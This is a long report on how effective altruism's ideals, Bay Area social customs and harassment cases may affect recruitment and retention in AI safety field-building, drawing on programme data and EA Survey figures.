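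Belonging to the movement gave her reasons to avoid reaching a conclusion about AI risk. If the risk was real, most of her teachers and colleagues were wrong, and if it wasn't, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake using the methods it was proud of, and she might have to leave. She eventually asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question, and they said yes.

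Her case shows how an effective altruist responded to AI risk, so it can't show that effective altruism repels people who fear AI. But it does show how combining effective altruism with AI risk can make the core claim about AI harder to assess on its merits, because she had come to treat that claim as a test of whether she belonged. The course's designer thought she was applying an unusually high standard of rigour, and rewrote a passage of the syllabus that she had found misleading.

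### Groups that start with AI

*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) compares AI safety groups with effective altruism community building ("CB"). It was written by an organiser who had run Stanford's effective altruism group and then helped set up MIT AI Alignment and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. At MIT, with similar levels of outreach, the AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as the effective altruism ones. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant skills. About two dozen winners of international competitions and students with serious research experience took part in the AI programmes, while very few took part in the others. The organiser reported similar but somewhat smaller gaps at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. Graduate students and professors were also more willing to get involved when the subject was AI.

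One reason offered was that many people who worked full-time on the risk, perhaps most, did not do so mainly out of concern for all people or for the distant future. Another was that paying student organisers or hiring a large venue looks odd in a charity, which was one of Banerjee's complaints, but less odd in a technical programme. Bad publicity seemed to matter less than expected, as most students saw the collapse of FTX as a story about cryptocurrency.

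This is probably the best evidence that dropping the bundled ideals brings in more people, but the fivefold difference in applications could also arise because MIT students like AI, even if none of them dislike effective altruism. An organiser could test this by offering the same AI course under both names and seeing who applied. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon added that few people there attended both kinds of event, so the AI group was reaching a different audience. That audience may include people who would have avoided effective altruism, been indifferent to it, or never heard of it.

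The organiser was unsure whether the new recruits would go on to careers in AI safety. The groups were too young for anyone to know, and strong ethical commitments might turn out to matter. Someone who joined for their own safety might also realise that they had only a tiny chance of making a difference, and do something else. Some might take jobs making AI more powerful. One commenter guessed that the groups produced about one such researcher for every 20 who worked on safety. Another thought that was too optimistic, and several knew people who had joined the groups and then applied for both kinds of job.

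The organiser did not want to remove effective altruism's ideas altogether. AI safety groups would still need to compare options and focus on results, and discussing the difference between a disaster that ends humanity and one that does not would lead naturally to the subject of future generations. Effective altruists did much of the organising and had written much of the reading, so students would meet them anyway, and some would become sympathetic to effective altruism. The best person to run a group was someone strongly motivated to reduce existential risk or improve the long-term future. Under this plan, a student could join without accepting effective altruism's other ideals, but would probably still encounter them.

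### How far apart the two communities should be

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), Barnes thought that AI safety had been largely inside effective altruism until about 2022 and had since grown well beyond it. He tentatively preferred that AI safety now expand by recruiting among AI researchers, and effective altruism by working on other causes and on the general question of how to do good. The two would still overlap, much as effective altruism overlaps with global health, a field that existed long before the movement and doesn't depend on it.

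One reply compared effective altruism to a university, where people learn what their options are and then leave to pursue one. Another described someone who attended the movement's 2023 London conference only because an acquaintance from an AI safety course suggested it, and who hadn't realised it would cover AI. The name gave no clue that the event was relevant, so the old arrangement could also lose people who cared about AI and, like this person, weren't repelled by effective altruism.

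Most of the worry in the discussion was about people who worked on global health, who were telling fellow attendees that they weren't sure the conferences were for them any more. They had plenty of alternatives outside effective altruism, far more than people who wanted to work on AI risk had. Effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while worldwide development assistance for health alone came to nearly $70 billion.

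Supporters of general effective altruism groups accepted that some talented people would like the AI framing and dislike effective altruism, but they thought the question of how to live a good life would attract others who would never sign up for a course on AI. In a 2020 survey of people in the movement, 42% mentioned local groups as an influence. Supporters also wanted people with the movement's values to be present when the crucial decisions about AI were made, and wanted the network to survive if the danger turned out differently than expected. Still, they hoped effective altruists would become a minority in AI safety, large enough to matter but too small to rely on trusting one another. They conceded that the existing route into good jobs selected partly for people who enjoyed spending time with effective altruists, which is unrelated to ability.

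### What applicants find now

The course that the Finnish organiser took is now the core of a much larger organisation, BlueDot Impact. The team that ran it and a sister course on alternatives to meat founded BlueDot in 2022 to concentrate on courses. BlueDot now traces its origins to "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" and says that more than 10,000 people have taken its courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. It calls itself a "philanthropic startup" and presents its work as protecting humanity.

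BlueDot has also looked beyond philosophers and students to experienced entrepreneurs. In *Startup studio* it reported attracting 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for their companies. When it approaches serial entrepreneurs about a particular problem, it tells them how large the threat is, why the problem needs their experience and where the money would come from. This is close to the direct appeal that Zabel recommended in her memo, but it also includes the offer of a job.

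Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, runs a programme for student organisers called Pathfinder. The application form for autumn 2026 describes it as a fellowship for students who organise university groups on technical AI safety or AI policy. Kairos covers expenses ranging from computing time to pizza, and pairs each student with an experienced organiser. The number of organisers it supports has grown from 15 a semester to over 100. Kairos's research training programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos reported in 2026 that many applicants said recent events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had prompted their interest. The news seems to have interested them in the subject, as reading groups used to do.

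MATS, a research fellowship that pairs about 120 people with about 100 mentors, goes further and checks whether applicants accept something like the core claim. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round. MATS asked them to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (MATS, 2026) compared those scores with the mentors' shortlists. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth and 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Most of this difference arose because low scorers tended to drop out before the mentors looked at anyone, and they may have been weaker in other ways too.

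The number of AI safety programmes an applicant had already taken part in barely predicted who would be shortlisted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, it scored 0.525, against 0.646 for the ranking of risks. Applicants therefore do better on the test if they see the danger as MATS does, whether or not they have spent years in the community. But connections still count. According to MATS's overview of the same round, references from AI safety organisations had a stronger link to selection than any other kind of reference, and a newcomer is unlikely to have one.

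None of these figures measures whether applicants had been involved in effective altruism or what they thought of it. The closest published figure comes from Leaf, a programme for teenagers that is not limited to AI. Half of its finalists reported no contact in the previous three months with effective altruism, 80,000 Hours, Scott Alexander's blog or a similar youth programme. Contact among the rest was usually brief, since only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such material. BlueDot or Kairos could find out more by adding a question about effective altruism to their application forms.

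### Outcomes without a comparison

The programmes do publish job outcomes. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programmes. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the university's student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, more than 80% of respondents from each recent cohort surveyed said they worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, so this is another case of survivorship bias.

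Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programmes, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who had not taken part, and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot stated that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or saying how many graduates it had counted. MATS was among the more open programmes. 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field without the programme.

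She suggested an inexpensive remedy based on the fact that these programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. They could compare the applicants who just got in with those who just missed. If the two groups were equally promising, any later difference in their careers would be due to the programme. Most cohorts are too small for this, so she proposed pooling them. MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed reviews of its impact, none of them public.

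Even a good study of this kind would measure only a programme's effect on the people who apply. To learn whether AI-only programmes attract people whom effective altruism would have put off, researchers would also need to know how applicants felt about the movement beforehand and how many similar people had turned away from effective altruism clubs.

A focus on results can put students off. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, found the ideas interesting but quit. She explained why to 34th Street Magazine in *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026): "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt." She objected to treating members as a means of changing other people's careers. An AI safety club that measures its success by placements could easily provoke the same reaction.

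The magazine also interviewed three former students of the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme in Berkeley that taught teenagers about AI risk and ideas from effective altruism. Two now do AI safety research. The third, whom the magazine calls Alice, said an instructor took her aside on the last night to argue that biology might explain why men did better in logical pursuits and in effective altruism. She was in tears by the end, and afterwards limited her contact with the community. Alice also distrusted the argument about AI, which she saw as a fear held by rich white men, so she isn't a clear example of someone who accepted it and left. But a student who did accept it could have had the same conversation, and limiting the syllabus to AI would not have prevented that.

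### Shared money, staff and directories

The money for the separate programmes still comes largely from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In July 2025 it handed its funding of AI safety student organisers to Kairos. The following year, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos thanked it for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. The grant came from the team for which Zabel had written her memo, which has since been renamed. In 2023, the jobs Open Philanthropy advertised on its catastrophic-risk teams included making grants for both AI safety field-building and effective altruism's university groups.

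Some programmes have changed hands. Kairos now runs the Global Challenges Project. Banerjee had pushed the two students who chose AI to apply for several workshops, including the project's. People also move between the organisations, and Dewi Erwan of BlueDot mentors MATS fellows who want to start field-building projects. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists a BlueDot course and Pathfinder among the ways to get "direct/increased engagement with EA".

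How much a group's funding matters depends on what a newcomer objects to. A student who dislikes debates about future generations can attend an AI safety reading group without ever learning who funds it. Someone who worries about being linked to effective altruism has more reason for caution, since a journalist could trace the group's funding in a few minutes. A student who wants a career in the field may eventually need the approval of the same few funders, whichever group they joined.

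Many students have no AI safety group at their university. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project to find founders for new groups, counts them at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. AISafety.info's *Join a community* counts about 60 in-person AI safety communities worldwide, mostly in major cities, and advises people who can't find one nearby to consider a local effective altruism or rationalist group.

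The University of Pennsylvania is on the Seeding Initiative's priority list. By 2024 the organisers of its effective altruism club had all graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety, leaving an empty Slack channel. A student, Hazem Hassan, has since revived the club, and he opened its first general meeting by talking about guide dogs and eye surgery.

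## Lifestyle norms in the Bay Area community

Many effective altruists and rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area find their jobs, housemates, friends and partners in the same circle. An organiser can take longtermism off a syllabus, but has little say over where students live or whom they meet once they move there to work on AI.

Some local customs are merely unfamiliar to a newcomer, such as a vegan lunch or a colleague having two partners. They become pressure when a newcomer is worse off for declining to join in. Harassment and assault are wrong whatever the local customs are. Arguments about the Bay Area scene often fail to separate customs, pressure and abuse, though a person could easily mind the pressure and not the customs. Nearly all the evidence comes from effective altruists and LessWrong readers, and little of it records what they thought about AI.

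### How common the customs are

Polyamory means being open to more than one romantic relationship at a time, with everyone's knowledge and consent. In a 2023 survey of 558 LessWrong readers, 17% preferred it, 56% preferred monogamy and 26% were unsure or had no preference. Of the 543 who said how many partners they had, 41 (under 8%) had more than one. *Polyamory is rational* (2019) reports the same 17% preference for polyamory among American respondents to the 2014 survey, compared with an estimated 5% of Americans who are consensually non-monogamous. The comparison is rough, because people can prefer polyamory without practising it.

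Figures for how common polyamory is among effective altruists in the Bay Area are guesses. An anonymous polyamorous woman who lives there wrote in *Polyamory and dating in the EA community* that she had heard the share was maybe 60%. A former data scientist in the movement gave TIME an estimate of about 30% for effective altruism as a whole. TIME investigated the movement in 2023 and found no current data. The anonymous woman stressed that most effective altruists are not polyamorous. She knew of smaller pockets of polyamory in London and Oxford, and thought it was quite rare in groups in the Global South.

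Communal living is also a minority habit among LessWrong readers. In the 2023 survey, 18% lived with roommates, fewer than lived alone (27%) or with a partner (35%). Most respondents (60%) did not go to meetups, and 73% said that meeting others from the community was not part of their everyday life. But half of the respondents lived outside the United States, so the survey probably understates how common communal living and in-person contact are in Berkeley or San Francisco.

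The other customs are harder to count. Effective altruism's surveys cover members' diets, but what people eat at home is weak evidence of what an organiser serves at a retreat. Blunt speech and self-experimentation both fit the rationalist wish to question habits that most people leave alone. Polyamory can also be a self-experiment. Some members talk of "polyhacking", or training oneself to be comfortable with polyamory, but the anonymous woman warned that not everyone can do this. People who assume they can fix any bad feeling may take a long time to notice that the arrangement doesn't suit them.

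### Pressure to join in

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan read effective altruism's books and blogs as a student in India, then moved to San Francisco after the pandemic and volunteered at the movement's conferences. She told TIME that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to persuade her to join their "polycules" (networks of people who date one another). She said that when she refused, they shamed or pressured her, and described monogamy as a product of jealousy and polyamory as more rational.

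In November 2022, after an incident of sexual harassment, a woman wrote on the movement's forum that its culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most access to money and jobs. She took the post down after one commenter called it bigoted against polyamorous people and another called it "net-negative for solving the problem".

The anonymous woman described a subtler pressure, which can arise even when everyone is polite. She said polyamory is more common among the most involved and highest-status members, so newcomers see more of it as they become more involved. They may come to think of it as part of belonging, or fall for someone polyamorous and find it hard to say that the arrangement won't work for them. Senior members can also pressure junior ones without meaning to.

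The sex ratio, which she put at about 70 men to 30 women in most of the movement's communities, adds to this. If 70 men at a conference afterparty each approach only one of 30 women, the average woman is approached more than twice. The same people may later meet as applicant and grantmaker. Polyamory makes such conflicts of interest more common because each person has more past and present partners, who have other partners in turn.

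### The TIME investigation

TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Much of it happened in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad.

Sonia Joseph, one of the seven, worked in AI research and had started reading effective altruist blogs at 12. When she was old enough to attend gatherings around Cambridge, Massachusetts, she found many of the men keen on "pickup artistry", a supposed system for getting women to sleep with them. In 2018, when she was 22 and still in college, she met a prominent man in AI who was connected to the movement and nearly twice her age. Over dinner, she said, he argued that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. She felt that he was grooming her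 and told her roommate, who confirmed their conversation to TIME.

Joseph later moved away from effective altruism, partly because of how it treated women. Of the people in the investigation, she comes closest to being someone the AI safety community lost because of the scene. But it was effective altruism that drew her in, and it is unclear from her account whether she worried about AI catastrophe before or after she left.

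The investigation also covered a Victorian house in San Francisco where effective altruists, AI researchers, rationalists and start-up founders lived together. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house often hosted effective altruism events, though it had no formal tie to the movement. In late 2021 a woman accused the house's male co-leader, her former boyfriend, of sexual misconduct. The female co-leader had a complaint of her own about him and recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned on her. He denied both allegations and eventually resigned as co-leader.

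The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One reasoned that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so there was a 27% to 96% chance that they were living with somebody who had done something horrible. The arithmetic works for a household of about 31 people whose chances are independent (1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%). But this is the chance that at least one person in the house had committed sexual assault, and the residents had to decide about one man. The calculation left out the only evidence about him, which was that two women had accused him. Rationalists often put numbers on their beliefs, and here doing so made a specific complaint look like a general fact about people.

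Julia Wise handled such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that supports the movement's groups and conferences. She told TIME that she had received roughly 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She said it was hard to tell whether the problem was worse in the movement than in the Bay Area generally, or anywhere else, because the movement has no membership roll. The women thought it was worse, and blamed the male majority, the overlap of work and private life, polyamory and the influence of rationalist groups.

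Interviews with people who had bad experiences can't show how common misconduct is, but they are better evidence of what happened after a complaint. Several of the women interviewed found the response as upsetting as the misconduct. Many of them asked TIME for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the jobs they wanted.

### What the inquiries found

CEA had begun looking into this before TIME published its article. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023) describes a project that also covered non-binary and trans people. Low, who worked with Wise on CEA's Community Health team, wrote that she was angry about what some of these people had gone through and sad about the good work the movement had lost as a result.

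A formal inquiry followed in Britain into Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the men TIME had described without naming. He was a board member of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed CEA. He resigned in February 2023, and the charities hired a law firm to investigate. According to Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and continued after Wise told him this was inappropriate. Some of the women could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. The boards banned him from their activities for two years and required him to take training. He called his actions "wrong and harmful", but said he was confused by the finding that he had kept contacting a woman who had asked him to stop.

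The boards attributed the harm to unequal power and the mixing of work and home. Polyamory played no part in their findings. That weakens the idea that polyamory is the main problem, since a monogamous senior man who hosts job candidates in his spare room creates much the same risk.

The boards also found mistakes in how the Community Health team had handled the case. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, no rule required her to pass the case to a colleague, and she alerted the full boards only after the TIME article. She apologised and said the team now reviewed its cases every month. In a recent difficult case, she said, two caseworkers had written up their views separately before comparing them. The team was also setting up a way to get outside opinions on complaints about anyone with power over it.

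In October 2024, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* described further reforms, including an updated anti-harassment policy. The next month, a male employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sent managers a document about a female colleague who organised the charity's events. It contained a sexualised description of a rape she had suffered outside work, speculation about her mental health, and an account of the two times he had asked her out. At least 11 of about 50 staff eventually had access to it, and for nine months nobody acted. She published her account, *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, in early 2026.

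She complained, and an outside lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. CEA still expected her to work in the same office as its author, so she resigned and appealed to the board. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. By the end of the appeal the author had left, and CEA had apologised, hired an experienced personnel manager and adopted a policy on personal relations at work. It also agreed to a settlement that left her free to publish. She doubted that another policy would solve the problem, because the author had sent the document to several of the people staff were supposed to report harassment to.

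She still likes effective altruism and gives to charities it recommends. Her case concerns a workplace in Britain and has no direct link to AI. It matters for AI safety mainly because CEA runs the EA Global conferences, through which some people have entered the field.

### Other reasons for keeping away

In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, Wise recalls reading LessWrong in 2011 and accepting that misaligned AI might be the end of everything, but she did not want to put money into the problem. She was committed to global health and disliked the competition from AI. The only way to help seemed to be donating to MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, whose work she didn't understand. She also wondered whether the end of everything would be so bad, given how much suffering there was. And the people who worried about AI all seemed to be "California tech guys", which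 was not her culture.

In 2017 a friend and co-worker of Wise's became alarmed about how soon powerful AI might arrive. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit who had pledged part of her income to charity, and Wise felt they were the same kind of person. Wise began to take the risk seriously and found that there were now projects she could follow, such as work on AI policy. She later thought she should have recognized her annoyance with "AI people" as a sign that group identity was influencing her more than logic.

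A reader objected that affinity had also changed Wise's mind, since she was moved by a worried friend and not by working through the arguments. Wise agreed, and said that people do choose which arguments to examine for arbitrary reasons. Her story is good evidence that a community's culture can delay a fair hearing for its arguments, though she had other reasons that might have delayed it anyway. Hearing the concern from someone unlike the people she had associated with it made the difference, which suggests a remedy that doesn't require anyone to live differently.

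*An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) gives different reasons. The interviewee joined the movement at university in Scotland and worked for One for the World, a charity that asks students to pledge 1% of their future income, and she still gives away 1% of her own. She came to dislike the constant talk of how to use each extra hour, and described senior people who sent young assistants to collect their laundry to free up time for AI. She felt that the movement tried to govern people's whole lives, down to what they ate, and left too little room for love or art. But she also regretted its turn from poverty towards AI and said she knew little about AI safety, so she belongs with the altruists put off by the focus on AI, like Olvera.

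One reader of the interview mentioned Qiaochu Yuan, whose case is closer to the pattern in question. Yuan had left a doctorate at Berkeley to work on AI safety with Yudkowsky and his organisations, where he taught at summer camps for young mathematicians. He had since written about what the reader called their "cultlike dynamics". The reader did not say whether Yuan still thinks AI is dangerous.

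Another person started adult life in the Bay Area, joined an effective altruist organisation straight after college, and quit at 26, in the month FTX collapsed. The reasons were burnout and a fear that AI safety work had mostly sped up AI, since people inspired by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had founded OpenAI and Anthropic. Shared houses and polyamory were not among the reasons. This person takes the danger seriously and rejects only the last part of the core claim, that work now can make catastrophe less likely.

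### The case for an unconventional community

When Wise first read LessWrong, worrying about AI was itself eccentric. A group that mocked strange ideas would probably have dropped the subject, and the field might have started years later. LessWrong readers were also enthusiastic about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which Wise thinks deserves much less attention than AI. She thinks subcultures produce a few valuable ideas and many that are pointless or harmful. The community's early concern about AI is therefore a point in favour of its tolerance for strange ideas, but it doesn't show that its members are right about relationships or housing.

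Many members like this way of living. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 16% of respondents had at some time been in a relationship with someone they met through the community. TIME's coverage was critical, but it reported that plenty of people, including many women, were enthusiastic about sharing partners. *Things that can make EA a good place for women* compares the movement favorably with academia, but concedes that its good points might not impress someone used to a feminist workplace. Polyamorous people can also face disapproval themselves. The anonymous polyamorous woman withheld her name partly because she expected that being open could hurt her in some careers.

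None of this justifies pressuring newcomers to join in. In a house where most people are polyamorous, a monogamous resident holds the minority view, and a tolerant group would leave her alone. People who question one taboo may tend to question others. If so, a community willing to think about AI in 2011 was bound to include some unusual households. That would explain why these customs are common, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to recruit for them.

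CEA made a similar defence, telling the second investigator that its staff valued frank conversation and could be unusually open with their managers, but he did not accept this as a mitigating factor. The woman who had complained pointed out that her own events team was just as open and that, to her knowledge, nobody on it had harassed anyone.

The anonymous woman's suggestions would leave people free to live as they like. She suggests keeping debates about relationship styles out of professional events, and she advises senior people to consider whom they may later hire or fund. For asking someone out, she recommends a website that reveals interest only when it is mutual.

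## Who leaves effective altruism, and why

Personal accounts like those from the Bay Area show that some people leave because of how the community lives, but not how common this is. The best figures come from effective altruism's surveys of its own members, mainly the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities now runs. It covers people who work on poverty and animal welfare as well as AI, and respondents' usual complaint about AI is that it gets too much attention. The results are therefore better evidence about altruists who dislike the focus on AI than about people who fear AI but are put off by effective altruism.

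### Members who expect to stay

*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited replies from anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or took part in the community, "however loosely". Rethink Priorities asked the 2,078 respondents how likely they were to still be involved in three years, assuming the community continued in roughly its current form. Of those who answered, 85.9% thought they were likely to stay, 9.4% put it at even odds and 4.7% thought it unlikely. The 2022 results were almost the same (84.1%, 10.9% and 5.1%).

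Satisfaction with the community has also been fairly steady. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, a decline small enough to be due to chance. The 2024 averages differed more between groups:

- 6.25 for people who got involved before 2010, and 7.55 for those who did so in 2024
- 7.24 for men, and 6.88 for everyone else
- 7.33 for highly engaged members, and 6.83 for the less engaged

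Highly engaged members were also more confident that they would stay, and men were slightly more confident than other respondents. White and non-white respondents gave nearly identical answers to both questions.

Involvement in effective altruism seems to affect the mental health of highly engaged people more strongly, both positively and negatively. Among them, 39.9% said effective altruism had improved their mental health and 18.3% said their mental health had worsened because of it, compared with 32.9% and 8.9% of less engaged members.

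Members seemed more comfortable with the community than with telling others they belonged to it. When Rethink Priorities asked whether they would feel comfortable bringing a friend to the community's spaces, 70% answered above the midpoint of the scale. When asked how comfortable they felt telling others about their own involvement, 53% did. The two questions used different scales, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that being associated with effective altruism can have downsides even for people who like the group.

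### Reasons for dissatisfaction

Rethink Priorities ran an extra survey from December 2023 to January 2024, about a year after FTX collapsed. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 soon after the collapse. The researchers invited people to explain any dissatisfaction in their own words, and 304 did. They then sorted the replies by topic and by how much each topic seemed to matter to the writer. These were the topics that people most often treated as very important:

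- how the community chooses between causes (22%)
- its leadership (20%)
- justice, inclusion and diversity (19%)
- scandals (18%)
- too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism (16%)

Diversity and inclusion ranked first, at 38%, when the researchers also counted people who thought a topic less important. Among the scandals, FTX was a very important reason for 13% of the writers, the dispute over OpenAI's board for 4%, and harassment for 3%.

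About 49 people (16% of 304) strongly objected to the focus on AI and related ideas. Most of them are also among the 22% who were unhappy with the choice of causes. The category combines two complaints that differ in their relevance to this report. It includes both a bed-net donor who thinks AI takes too much of the money and an AI researcher who accepts the danger but is tired of hearing about the far future. Such donors probably outnumber such researchers, because members who give AI a high priority tend to be more satisfied with the community. Some of these researchers may also be among the people who complained about elitism or groupthink.

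Many respondents had pulled back without leaving. Compared with a year earlier, 39% were less engaged and 29% more engaged. While 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, only 5.5% had stopped attending events, 4.3% had stopped working on any of its projects and 2.5% had stopped donating. People who had left completely were unlikely to see the survey, so these figures probably understate the losses.

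### What friends and colleagues say about leavers

The 2019 EA Survey asked respondents about people they knew who had left effective altruism. Of 1,553 respondents, 27% knew someone who had once been engaged in it and no longer was. That share rose to 72% among respondents who knew more than ten members well enough to ask a favour.

These respondents were asked to think of one person who might have been a good fit for the community, and to tick every reason that seemed to apply. Of the 421 people described:

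- 31% had lacked interest in the ideas
- 30% had had bad experiences with other effective altruists
- 28% had found no concrete way to put the ideas into practice
- 25% had lacked friends or a community who shared the interest
- 21% had been through a change in their circumstances

Respondents mentioned bad experiences and changed circumstances more often for the most engaged of these leavers, and lack of interest less often, presumably because these people had once liked the ideas. "Bad experiences" could cover anything from a rude comment online to harassment, so the 30% can't be read as the share who objected to a bundled ideal. Ninety-nine respondents added details, and some described leavers who had found effective altruism too demanding, held different values or wanted it to be more left-wing.

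These are guesses, and people may give their friends a tactful reason for leaving. But first-hand answers have problems too. In the same survey, 18% of respondents said their own interest had fallen over the past year. The most common explanation was being too busy (18% of those who explained), which can also mean that something else had become more appealing. The next most common were a mismatch over causes (12%) and the feeling that they had little more to gain (10%).

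Respondents to the 2020 survey were asked what they personally disliked about effective altruism. The most common answers from the 540 people who replied were elitism, a lack of diversity and no interest in the main causes. Some disliked the movement's high standards. A Rethink Priorities researcher reread those comments and found that about three-quarters didn't seem to be about members looking down on others. Many of these respondents felt bad because the movement asked so much of them, or because everyone else seemed so talented. A person could easily feel the same way in an AI safety group, but the survey doesn't show whether any of these respondents had joined because of AI.

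Around the start of 2021, Ben West of CEA interviewed about 20 people about why highly engaged members leave. He chose people his colleagues thought understood the subject, so most of what he heard was again second-hand. Without prompting, 11 said that members leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict, seven mentioned a major life event, and five mentioned burnout or poor mental health.

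A reader asked West to break down the group of nine, because disagreeing about causes is quite different from falling out with someone. Five people had mentioned cultural fit, four had mentioned conflict and only one had mentioned disagreement over causes, with some overlap. West's interviewees thought culture was a bigger reason for leaving than causes were, whereas current members most often complain about causes. People may be more willing to stay in a community when they dispute its priorities than when they dislike its company, but this is only a guess because there were so few interviews.

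West also asked why people stay. The most common reason, named by 12 interviewees, was friends or community. Similarly, respondents to the 2019 survey could choose up to three things that kept them involved, and 43% chose personal contacts, 27% a local group and 21% Scott Alexander's blog. Organisers who want to separate AI safety from the social scene around it might keep some people from leaving by doing so, but they could also remove the main reason others stay.

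### Estimates of the drop-out rate

Insiders often call the gradual loss of commitment "value drift". Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed six estimates of it in *More empirical data on ‘value drift’* (2020). He counted people as drop-outs only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on paths it considers high-impact.

One estimate of retention comes from the EA Survey. About 1,500 people took it in 2014, and in 2018 only 885 respondents said they had joined EA by 2014, roughly 60% of the earlier number. Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, preferred this comparison to tracking email addresses. Only 15% of the people who gave an address in 2015 used the same one in the 2018 survey, but people change addresses. The comparison of totals has errors in both directions. Some long-standing members answered in 2018 but not in 2014, which hides some departures, while others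 were still involved but skipped the 2018 survey, which overstates departures.

A year after Todd's review, CEA checked whether people who had used its events, forum or other services in 2020 did so again in 2021. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* reports that automatic matching found 50–70% of them, depending on the group. CEA then looked up the employees of effective altruist organisations whom the matching had missed, and only about six of the original 129 employees seemed to have left.

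| Group | Period | Share who left | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2014 EA Survey respondents (about 1,500) | 4 years | About 40% | Wildeford |
| Members of Giving What We Can | 5 years | About 26% | Wildeford |
| CEA's 2011 team (17) | 9 years | 18% | *More empirical data on ‘value drift’* |
| Everyone at a 2014 CEA retreat (69) | 6 years | 14% | *More empirical data on ‘value drift’* |
| Speakers at that retreat (24) | 6 years | 4% | *More empirical data on ‘value drift’* |
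| Staff of effective altruist organisations (129) | 1 year | About 5% | *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* |

The dropout rate depends mostly on how involved people were at the start. Todd's own five-year estimates, which count people who became less involved as well as those who left, were about 10% for people who were highly engaged and had friends in the movement, 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged members, 30% for keen supporters with weaker social ties, and 40% for people who had pledged donations but were barely involved otherwise. He warned that the movement had not yet been through a major public scandal. FTX collapsed two years later, so his estimates may now be too low.

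Todd's definition of a drop-out also makes it hard to tell from his figures who leaves over a bundled ideal. Suppose an AI safety researcher stops attending events because she dislikes the philosophy, but keeps her job. She has left the community, but Todd would not count her as a drop-out because her work is still high-impact. His figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how much work the movement loses, but they could miss people who accept the case about AI and reject the community.

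For comparison, West spent a day looking for drop-out rates in other movements and published the results in *Retention in EA* (2021). He estimated five-year drop-out rates of 54% for the most committed teenagers in some large Southern Baptist youth groups, 53–77% for vegetarians, and 15–51% for people who had signed up for Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. He tentatively concluded that effective altruism was slightly better than average at keeping its committed members. A reader objected that the church figure counted teenagers as drop-outs if their involvement had fallen from high to moderate. Only 8% had fallen below moderate, which would make the churches look better than effective altruism. But the researchers had found their sample through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, so they had probably also missed people who had left.

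In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism reported that engagement with its programmes had grown by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. Engagement can grow this much even when many people leave. For example, a group of 1,000 that loses 200 people in a year and gains 420 grows by 22%.

### The people a survey misses

Most of the survey results suffer from survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people join and 40 leave before the next survey. If 86% of the remaining 60 expect to stay, the headline figure would be 86%, but those people would make up only about 52 of the original 100. The 40 is an illustration, though it is close to the survey-based estimate of losses over four years.

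The same bias affects the reasons people give. Suppose 13 of the 100 dislike the community's views on the far future, and 10 of those 13 are among the 40 who leave. The survey then includes only three such people out of 60, or 5%. Organisers might conclude that these views hardly bother anyone, when they could have contributed to a quarter of the departures.

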